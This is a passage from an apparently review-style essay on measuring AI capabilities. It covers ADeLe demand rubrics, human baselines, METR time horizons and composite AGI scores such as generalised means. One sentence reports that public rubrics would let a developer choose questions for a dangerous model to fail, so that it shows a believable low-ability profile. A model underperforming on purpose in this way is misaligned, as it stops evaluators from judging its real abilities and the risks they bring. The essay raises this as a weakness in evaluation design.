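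The evidence therefore supports an ordinal scale, and nothing in the paper supports the claim that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. The steps between levels might turn out to be roughly equal for areas of knowledge, where stages of education provide an outside reference, but the paper leaves calibration against real success rates to future work.

### What the scores still depend on

Zhou and colleagues write that their ability estimates are completely independent of other tasks and AI systems. This is right about other systems but too strong about tasks. A question at level 4 for natural sciences may also be at level 4 for logical reasoning, and the selection rule keeps such questions. If a model solves 80% of the level-4 science questions that need little logic and 40% of those that need a lot, its success rate at level 4 is 60% when the two kinds are equally common. When nine out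 of ten need a lot of logic, the rate is 44%, and the model's estimated knowledge of science falls below level 4 even though the model is the same. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the results depend on how demands correlate in the battery. Questions with a high level on only one scale would reduce the problem, but they are hard to find.

The supply of hard questions is uneven too. At level 5, the curve for applied sciences has 1,390 questions, while quantitative reasoning has 51 and verbal expression has one. Strong models still solve many level-5 questions, so their abilities can exceed 5 only by extrapolation. If a model's success rate falls steadily from 95% at level 1 to 80% at level 5, extending the curve gives an ability of about 8.6. A rate of 83% at level 5 would raise the result to 9.7, more than a whole level higher.

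The fit includes an artificial point with no successes at level 20 so that every curve eventually falls. This assumption is reasonable, but it can produce an ability score even where the ratings are a poor guide to difficulty. Among questions where spatio-physical reasoning was the highest demand, success didn't fall as the rated level rose, unlike on the other 17 scales. The authors attribute this to a shortage of suitable questions, and a model's spatial score will mean little until they add more.

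The choice of questions also limits what the profiles cover. The benchmarks come mainly from papers at AI conferences in 2024. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, because a language model had to be able to grade the results. They then removed 16% of the questions because GPT-4o judged the answer key wrong, the question ambiguous or the answer subjective. Later they removed another 12% because GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. After this cleaning, a manual check of 100 grades found 98 correct. But the remaining items are short text questions with clear answers, so the profiles give little evidence of how well a model works with images or robots, or on long projects in which an AI agent acts on its own.

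The strongest model in the study, o1, dates from December 2024 and already solved 84% of the questions. Later models will score nearer the top of the battery, where it distinguishes least between models. Zhou and colleagues expect to need levels above 5, and say that adding them must not change the existing levels, so that old scores stay valid. New models can be tested with fewer questions, as a reduced version of the battery with 6,179 questions gave similar profiles for all 15 models.

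Public rubrics also create an opportunity for cheating. According to the supplement, a developer could use them to choose which questions to make a dangerous model fail, so that it would show a believable profile of low abilities.

### Later uses of the scales

The most detailed reuse concerns questions about time. Researchers usually divide these into arithmetic, such as adding 40 days to a date, and semantics, such as working out which of two events came first. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this division corresponds to two abilities. Two of its four authors, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, also worked on ADeLe, so the study isn't fully independent.

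They used GPT-4o to rate nine datasets, five of which were already in ADeLe, and then had a second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rate the data again. They compared the two sets of labels with *r*<sub>WG</sub> and Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is a useful addition because it accounts for how common each level is. If nearly every question is at level 1, two raters will mostly agree even if neither reads carefully, and alpha discounts that agreement.

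The ratings didn't follow the division. The Test of Time benchmark has separate arithmetic and semantic parts, but 679 semantic questions were rated level 3 or higher for quantitative reasoning, compared with 41 arithmetic ones. Two kinds of semantic question required calculation. When the researchers looked for the main differences among all the questions on the 18 scales, they found mostly a contrast between more and less demanding datasets, with no grouping by type.

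Abbood and colleagues then trained six small models on one type of question at a time. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on the dataset used for training but changed by only −3.2 to +1.1 points on a different dataset of the same type. The experiment's labels don't depend on the ratings, so it supports the audit's finding that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. It doesn't show whether the models lacked a shared skill to improve or just learned the format of each dataset.

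In a further experiment, the researchers selected one set of training questions rated higher for quantitative than for logical reasoning, and another set rated the other way round. Neither set produced larger gains on the matching type of question. They conclude that knowledge matters more in these benchmarks than either kind of reasoning. The result could also be evidence against the two scales, if each is supposed to measure an ability that training can improve. But the differences between the two ratings were small. Of the 2,726 questions selected for quantitative reasoning, 2,479 had ratings that differed by only one level, which is within the usual disagreement between raters. Quantitative reasoning was the single highest demand in only 15 of the 8,530 training questions.

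When the study used a narrower battery, the researchers had to drop four of the 18 scales from their ability profiles, because the questions about time covered too few levels or too few questions qualified for the curve. Anyone who rates a specialised benchmark is likely to get a partial profile too.

Researchers have also started to use the rubrics in work on propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes prompts by their 18 demand levels. New rubrics for propensities would need a different kind of curve, because a system can be too cautious or too reckless. Its success may therefore peak in the middle of a scale and fall towards both ends, whereas more logical ability never makes a logic problem harder.

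## Setting the unit by human performance

As with the OECD's indicators, the same level may be harder to reach on one ADeLe scale than on another, so a model with an ability of 4 in natural sciences and 3 in attention isn't necessarily better at science than at paying attention. Other criterion-referenced scales have the same problem. If one tester counts how many two-digit numbers someone can remember and another rates metacognition in levels, nobody can say whether seven numbers is a better result than level 3. Data on people would make the two comparable. If 60% of adults can remember seven numbers but only 10% reach level 3 in metacognition, level 3 is the rarer achievement.

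Researchers have proposed three ways to use human performance as a common reference: a system's percentile in a human sample, the share of the world's population that can solve a task, and the time an expert needs to complete it.

### Percentiles in a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a testing protocol for their ten faculties. A large sample of people takes the same tests as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. For each faculty, the evaluator calculates the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. A system that does better than 820 out of 1,000 people on the reasoning tests is at the 82nd percentile for reasoning. The ten percentiles form the system's profile.

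The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues want a wide range of people, but they set these limits because they also want to know how a system would do in real situations, which often require knowledge from school and adult life. Giving people and systems equal access to tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, people should be able to do so too, but then the test measures searching rather than memory.

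According to the paper, a system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together, because few people are below the median in everything. If the ten scores follow a normal distribution and each pair correlates at 0.5, only about 9% of people are below the median in all ten, and only they would be outperformed in every faculty by a system just above the median in each. The 99th percentile is a much stronger standard, because at most 1% of people do better in any one faculty, and so at most 10% do better in at least one of the ten.

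Percentiles put every faculty on the same range, but they only rank performance. With normally distributed scores, going from the 50th to the 84th percentile takes the same gain in score as going from the 84th to the 98th. Percentiles also can't show progress beyond the best person in the sample. A system that narrowly beats that person and one that is a thousand times faster and more accurate both outperform 100% of the sample.

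The best score in the sample is also a poor estimate of the human limit, because another sample of 1,000 people would probably have a different top score. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They add that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to cover the full range of human ability. For example, a thousand randomly chosen adults probably don't include a leading mathematician.

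### The quality of existing human baselines

Few benchmarks have human data that would meet this standard. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Peter Romero, Wei and others, reports that the review found small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results with no estimate of uncertainty. These faults can reverse a conclusion. If ten people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the margin of error on their average is roughly 10 points. A model that beats that average by 5 points may be no better than the average person in the population they were drawn from.

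Many papers don't give readers enough information to judge how models compare with people. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports for models that process images. A language model located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the source. Only 49 reports had a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for the people and one stated the resolution of their screens. Someone who has ten seconds to read a crowded chart will do worse than someone who has ten minutes, so a human score is hard to interpret without the test conditions.

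Better reporting would take little effort. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI system's. If developers call the baseline "expert", they must also name the participants' fields of expertise. If there is no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another point of comparison. These requirements make poor baselines easier to spot, but they don't produce the missing data.

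### Rarity in the world population

Romero and colleagues tried to get a reference for the whole of humanity from tests that people had already taken. They define the level of a task by how rare success is:

level = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and the base *B* is how many times rarer success becomes at each higher level. With a base of 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, one that 10% can do is at level 1, and one that 1% can do is at level 2. The original ADeLe levels also used a base of 10, but only as a rule of thumb. Romero and colleagues wanted to find the base that fits each scale.

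Their reference population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so the average is lower than in DeepMind's sample of educated adults. A system could therefore be above the human average for one group and below it for the other. The researchers acknowledge that their choice makes "human level" easier for AI to reach.

They collected questions that don't require pictures from five sources.

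| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA (school skills) | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS (mathematics and science) | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 in many countries | 300 |
| ICAR (reasoning) | Mostly students, with about three quarters of the original sample in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank (reasoning) | 168,415 British adults, mostly middle-aged or older | 13 |
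| ReliabilityBench (various) | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups represents the world's population, so the researchers had language models adjust the success rates. For example, 19% of pupils correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his steps in one PISA question. The researchers gave the model the question, this percentage and a description of the pupils, and asked it to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would answer correctly, taking into account schooling, age, health and forgetting.

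Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers tested a smaller extrapolation. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. The table compares the error of these predictions with the error of using the subgroup's rate unchanged. The error is the average gap from the true rate, in percentage points.

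| Test | Error, unchanged rate | Error, language models | Correlation, unchanged rate | Correlation, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 6.8 | 3.0 to 4.3 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS | 12.9 | 12.1 to 16.4 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

On ICAR, the adjustment roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, the adjusted rates had a smaller error than the unchanged rates for only two of the five models, and a lower correlation with the true rates for all five. The figures for unchanged rates are averages across subgroups, so this is only a rough comparison, but the adjustment shows no sign of having helped on TIMSS.

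The failures on TIMSS also followed a pattern. The correlation was about 0.59 for one cluster of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 for another, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to cultural distance and say it shows that the method doesn't fail at random. Even if they are right, a method that works best for English-speaking countries is badly suited to estimating success rates for the world's population, most of which lives elsewhere.

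The language models' estimates of success rates for the world also varied. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual success rates by an average of 9 percentage points, while the other four models' differed by 43 to 45 points. If 60% of pupils solve a question, an estimate 9 points lower is 51%, or level 0.3 with a base of 10, and an estimate 43 points lower is 17%, or level 0.8. No data show which is closer to the world's actual success rate.

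### A different base for each ability

The researchers then compared the estimated rarity of success with the ADeLe level of each question. For each scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line gives the base. The third column below shows how rare success is at level 4, calculated from the base alone.

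| Scale | Fitted base | Success at level 4, from the base | Success at level 4, from the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 89,000 |
| Attention and scan | 17.2 | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 680 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 21 |

If these bases are right, about one person in 680 could match the knowledge of a model at level 4 in both knowledge and volume, but only one in a million could match its volume. Comparing the raw levels on an ability profile would therefore be misleading. The paper describes the base for comprehension as approximately 1, so that scale would hardly separate people at all. With a base of exactly 1, every level would be equally easy.

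The last column shows that these figures depend on how one uses the fit. A base describes only the slope, and the fitted lines don't start from zero. Including the starting point, with the paper's own formula for difficulty, reduces the gap between volume and knowledge from a factor of about 1,500 to about 65, but doesn't change the order of the scales. Each scale's fit also uses at most five averages, and the line for mind modelling sloped the wrong way, probably because it had too few hard questions.

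A more serious weakness is that the success rates behind the fits are language models' estimates for the world population, though some of the paper's discussion reads as if the bases described the errors of AI systems. Language models also assigned the levels, so the bases describe how one set of AI judgements relates to another, with human results only as a starting point. They are good evidence that a uniform base of 10 needs checking, but not that the right base for volume is 32.

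Data from existing tests could hardly settle the matter at the higher levels. A sample of 189 people, for instance, can't show that only one person in 88,000 would succeed. The scale also ends at the rarest possible human success, which, with about 8 billion people alive, is level 6.6 with a base of 32 and level 14 with a base of 5.1. If nobody can do a task, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level. Rarity spreads out the top of the human range better than percentiles do, but it can't measure how far a system is beyond the best human.

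Equal steps in rarity needn't be equal steps in ability either. Suppose men's heights are normally distributed with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. One man in 10 is taller than 184.0 cm, one in 100 is taller than 191.3 cm, and one in 1,000 is taller than 196.6 cm. Each step makes such men ten times rarer, but the first adds about 7 cm and the second about 5 cm. Romero and colleagues call their levels a ratio scale. The levels have a clear unit and zero, but for measuring the rarity of success, not the ability behind it.

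### The time an expert needs

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Hours are a familiar unit, and tasks can always be longer, so a model's horizon can keep rising after it has passed the best person's score on a short test.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

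1. Human experts attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They usually have the same instructions and tools as the AI system.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task.

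If *P* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes, the curve is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

The left side is zero when *P* is 50%, so the horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>. For example, if *α* is 4.2 and *β* is 0.6, the horizon is 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128 minutes. The same model would have an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. The equation is an item response model in which human time replaces an estimated difficulty.

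A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes human experts. The AI system itself is usually several times faster. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

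Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. Cotra gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

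### Whether equal ratios of time are equal gains

Time is a ratio scale, but a tenfold increase in a model's time horizon may not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for the AI systems and allowed it to rise along a curve with the time humans take, whereas METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time.

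The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks that take a person 2 minutes were about as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted success on withheld groups of tasks better than a straight line did, mostly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

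Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated the systems' abilities directly and rescaled them, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's plot may therefore be a good measure of software ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

The unit is less useful for abilities where the time a person needs is a poor predictor of how difficult a task is for a machine. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes a person a long time but is trivial for a computer. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across such tasks. A horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be used to compare human and AI ability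 in general.

The choice of tasks and people also affects what an hour means. METR's experts had an average of about five years' experience, but they were new to each task, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone familiar with the project would often be faster. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The November update added some tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

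### How accurate the human times are

METR collected far more human data than most benchmark designers do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reports more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. But only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer sets of tasks succeeded, and METR averages only the successful times. If one engineer finishes a task in three hours and three others give up after eight, the task counts as three hours long. For 29% of the tasks in the later set of 228, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead.

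*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for these problems. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 or 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the times by the same number doesn't affect the rate of growth. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

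Uncertainty is greatest for the best models. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but few were near the limit of the newest models. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

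When a model solves nearly every task, analysts have to assume where it would start to fail. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the method to answers Astra gives without written reasoning, on a different set of 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the analysis adds ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, each with an assumed score of zero.

Real tasks of that length would be better, but they are expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so 30 tasks of 40 hours each would take 4,800 hours of expert work, nearly twice the total for the original paper. Thirty month-long tasks would take about 19,000 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will go from a week to a month in about seven months, so testers will probably have to rely more on estimated human times just when those times matter most.

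## Combining several abilities into one score

A profile of ten or 18 abilities ranks two systems only when one does at least as well as the other on every ability. Otherwise, ranking them requires deciding how much strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Any rule for combining scores includes such a decision, even if it is unstated.

### What different averages assume

Suppose evaluators have measured three abilities on scales from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of a skilled adult.

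| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores, so the extra 0.3 on each of two abilities makes up for the missing 0.6 on the third. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

Both belong to a family called generalised means:

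*M<sub>p</sub>* = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s<sub>n</sub>*<sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

The power mean equals the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches −∞. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) describes how easily one component can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *p*). The minimum has an elasticity of 0, since higher scores elsewhere cannot make up for the lowest one. The geometric mean has an elasticity of 1, and the arithmetic mean has an infinite elasticity because it allows unlimited replacement.

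The arithmetic and geometric means also require different kinds of scale. Multiplying all scores for one ability by a constant can change which system has the higher arithmetic mean, so that mean requires comparable units across abilities. The same change multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, but the geometric mean requires a true zero, where a score of 0 means no ability. If the third test above was too hard to detect an ability of 0.1, the second profile's geometric mean should have been 0.43 instead of 0.

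### A percentage for AGI

The best-known combined score comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper takes ten domains from CHC theory, leaving out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and gives each domain 10% of the total.

Each domain consists of narrower abilities, each worth a fixed number of points. The tests include clinical tasks, school examinations and AI benchmarks with pass marks. In one clinical task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker works out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. To earn the two points for common sense, a system must score above 85% on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical knowledge, and above 80% on a test of commonsense morality, without search tools. To earn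 both points for science, it needs the top grade in two of three subjects in the American Advanced Placement examinations. The questions on memory storage are about earlier conversations, such as the ending of a draft novel the user showed the system the day before.

The result is a specification rather than a finished dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. Their own grades, in percentage points of the total, were as follows.

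| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point rise comes from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. The weights within each domain also affect the total. Planning is worth one point and speech recognition four, so a system that transcribes speech perfectly but can't plan loses only one point for it.

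The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could reliably learn something in one session and use it in a later one. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs, so that working memory substitutes for long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Models can now finish some tasks that take a person a working week, so the workarounds may compensate for more than Hendrycks and colleagues expected, at least in software.

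Nobody seems to have published scores for models later than GPT-5. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still builds on the 2025 domains. The 57% is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Penalising uneven profiles

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets a system look general while it fails completely in an essential domain. His alternative doesn't settle on one value of *p*. It takes the average of the generalised mean as *p* runs from −1 to 1:

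coherence score = ½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> *M<sub>p</sub>* d*p*

A system with equal scores in every domain has the same *M<sub>p</sub>* for every *p*, so its coherence score equals its ordinary average. The more uneven the scores, the further *M<sub>p</sub>* drops as *p* decreases. Fourati used a version of the domain scores in which GPT-5's total is 58%.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
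|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with a millionth, which keeps a single zero from making the whole mean zero. Using a thousandth instead would give 31%.

The range of *p* affects the score even more. Almost all of GPT-5's area lies above *p* = 0, so averaging from 0 to 1 would give about 46%, and averaging from −3 to 1 about 12%. Fourati chose −1 to 1 because lower values of *p* make the score depend almost entirely on the weakest domain, while higher values hide failures. That is a reasonable motive, but it doesn't determine these exact limits.

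The coherence score also depends heavily on small differences near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 1% of the human level, its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, but its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 36%. The pass marks make this worse, because a system that narrowly misses all of them gets the same zero as one with no memory.

How abilities are grouped can also change the result. The CHC list reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. Merging the two here would give a combined domain score of 20%, leave no domain at zero, and yield a coherence score of about 55%. Fourati shows that applying a geometric mean inside the domains would cut GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%, or to 5% without the weights, so he regards 24% as an upper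 bound.

In support of the measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version of the model, which is closer to the measure's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This support is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability have no common unit. The match also depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 85% of ARC-AGI-2, but *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports a score of 0.43% on the newer ARC-AGI-3.

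Fourati also applied the formula to four models' scores on 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on 16 of them, so it came first with every value of *p* he tried. The order of the other three models is less certain, as the means of two of them show.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2% | 39.7% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

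GPT-5.1 has the higher average, but Claude leads under both stricter rules. This is partly because Claude scored 36.2% on understanding computer screens, while GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%. Claude also scored higher on a very hard mathematics contest, 1.6% to 1.0%. If GPT-5.1 had matched Claude on that contest alone, its harmonic mean would be 14.2%, so a difference of 0.6 points on one benchmark accounts for more than half of the gap between their harmonic means.

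### Keeping breadth and depth apart

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated depth and breadth separately instead of combining them into a total. Depth runs from "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman". Breadth is either narrow or general. For example, they rated Deep Blue "virtuoso" at the narrow task of chess and ChatGPT "emerging" as a general system. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the scheme placed leading language models at the "emerging" level and no public system at "competent AGI".

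This scheme still needs a rule for combining scores, because a competent AGI must reach the median on "most" cognitive tasks. If the median is 0.5 and "most" means at least two abilities out of three, a system scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0 passes despite failing completely on one ability. A system scoring 1, 0.4 and 0.4 fails, although both average 0.6, because an exceptional score on one ability can't make up for below-median scores on the other two. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to count or what proportion a system must master.

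Hernández-Orallo and colleagues made a more mathematical separation in 2021, when they introduced a measure of generality. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) explains that the measure starts from a curve of a system's success rate at each level of difficulty, averaged over many kinds of task.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
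| System A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| System B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| System C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose two systems, A and B, both have an average success rate of 60%. A can do any task up to difficulty level 3, whereas B, like a specialist, fails many easy tasks and solves many hard ones. A system is more capable if its average success rate is higher, and more general if its success rate drops more sharply as difficulty increases.

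Dhar and colleagues' printed formula doesn't separate the two. It defines generality as 1/*S*, where *S*² is the sum of squared distances from the average difficulty, each weighted by the success rate. That gives 0.71 for A and 0.41 for B, as intended, but only 0.32 for C, even though C solves everything. Measuring how gradually success declines would avoid this, because a sharp drop would count as equally general at whatever difficulty it occurred. Both versions need a single scale of difficulty for tasks as different as translation and navigation, and the human-based units available so far don't reliably provide one.

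### Whether to publish a single figure

Dhar and colleagues argue against measuring "intelligence" at all. In their comparison, models that do well on ARC-AGI don't consistently do well in human preference ratings or on practical tasks. They propose dropping the assumption of a hidden trait and evaluating expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They also prove that testing on *n* tasks instead of one tightens the guarantee about performance on new tasks by a factor of roughly √*n*.

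That guarantee holds only if the tasks are drawn at random from the distribution, and benchmark tasks are not. Expected performance is also a weighted average, and whoever defines the distribution chooses the weights. The paper's better argument is that an average can give the same score to a system that fails only trivial tasks and one that fails only the hardest. This is a good reason to publish the whole curve.

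Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks whether the components of a total share a scale and whether the trade-offs are acceptable for the intended use. In legal research, for example, excellent arithmetic doesn't make up for a citation that nobody can find. Even with equal weights, components on which systems differ more have a larger effect on the ranking. Totals can also hide change. In one dataset that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the typical model's average moved by less than one percentage point, while its scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven.

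Aguilera Briones audited the label at the top of the scale, AGI. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. The claim held only under the performance-based family. It failed under three others, including the psychometric family, to which the CHC score belongs, and could not be settled under the economic one without evidence about the replacement of workers. He did all the scoring himself, so other raters might disagree, but the definitions clearly conflict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition. The choice of definition may also have financial consequences, since OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining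 AGI as an AI that can earn $100 billion in profit.

The reasons for using a single score are mostly practical. Readers can follow one number over several years more easily than ten. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. A single score also makes selective reporting harder. A developer with a ten-part profile can advertise only the three best parts, but a total with fixed domains and weights includes the failures too. This works only if the developer can't choose the rule for combining scores after seeing the results.

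Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead, since a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile of ability scores alongside the total. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* uses the profile to examine what kind of advance each missing ability would need.

Publishing a total next to the profile, using a rule fixed in advance, keeps most of the benefits of both. Readers can then check whether a conclusion depends on the rule. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no sensible rule would rank it lower, but the size of its lead depends almost entirely on the rule. Because no domain can exceed 100%, every generalised mean reaches 100% only when all ten domains do, so evaluators can decide whether a system meets this definition of AGI without averaging the scores. But a figure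 such as "57% of the way" has meaning only in relation to the chosen tests, weights and mean.

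## Whether the scales are valid and comparable

Any rule for combining scores works only if the scores are sound. If a "reasoning" score mostly reflects knowledge, averaging it with a knowledge score counts knowledge twice. If the same questions measure different things in people and in AI systems, a person and an AI system with equal scores may not be equally able.

### Four kinds of evidence for a reasoning scale

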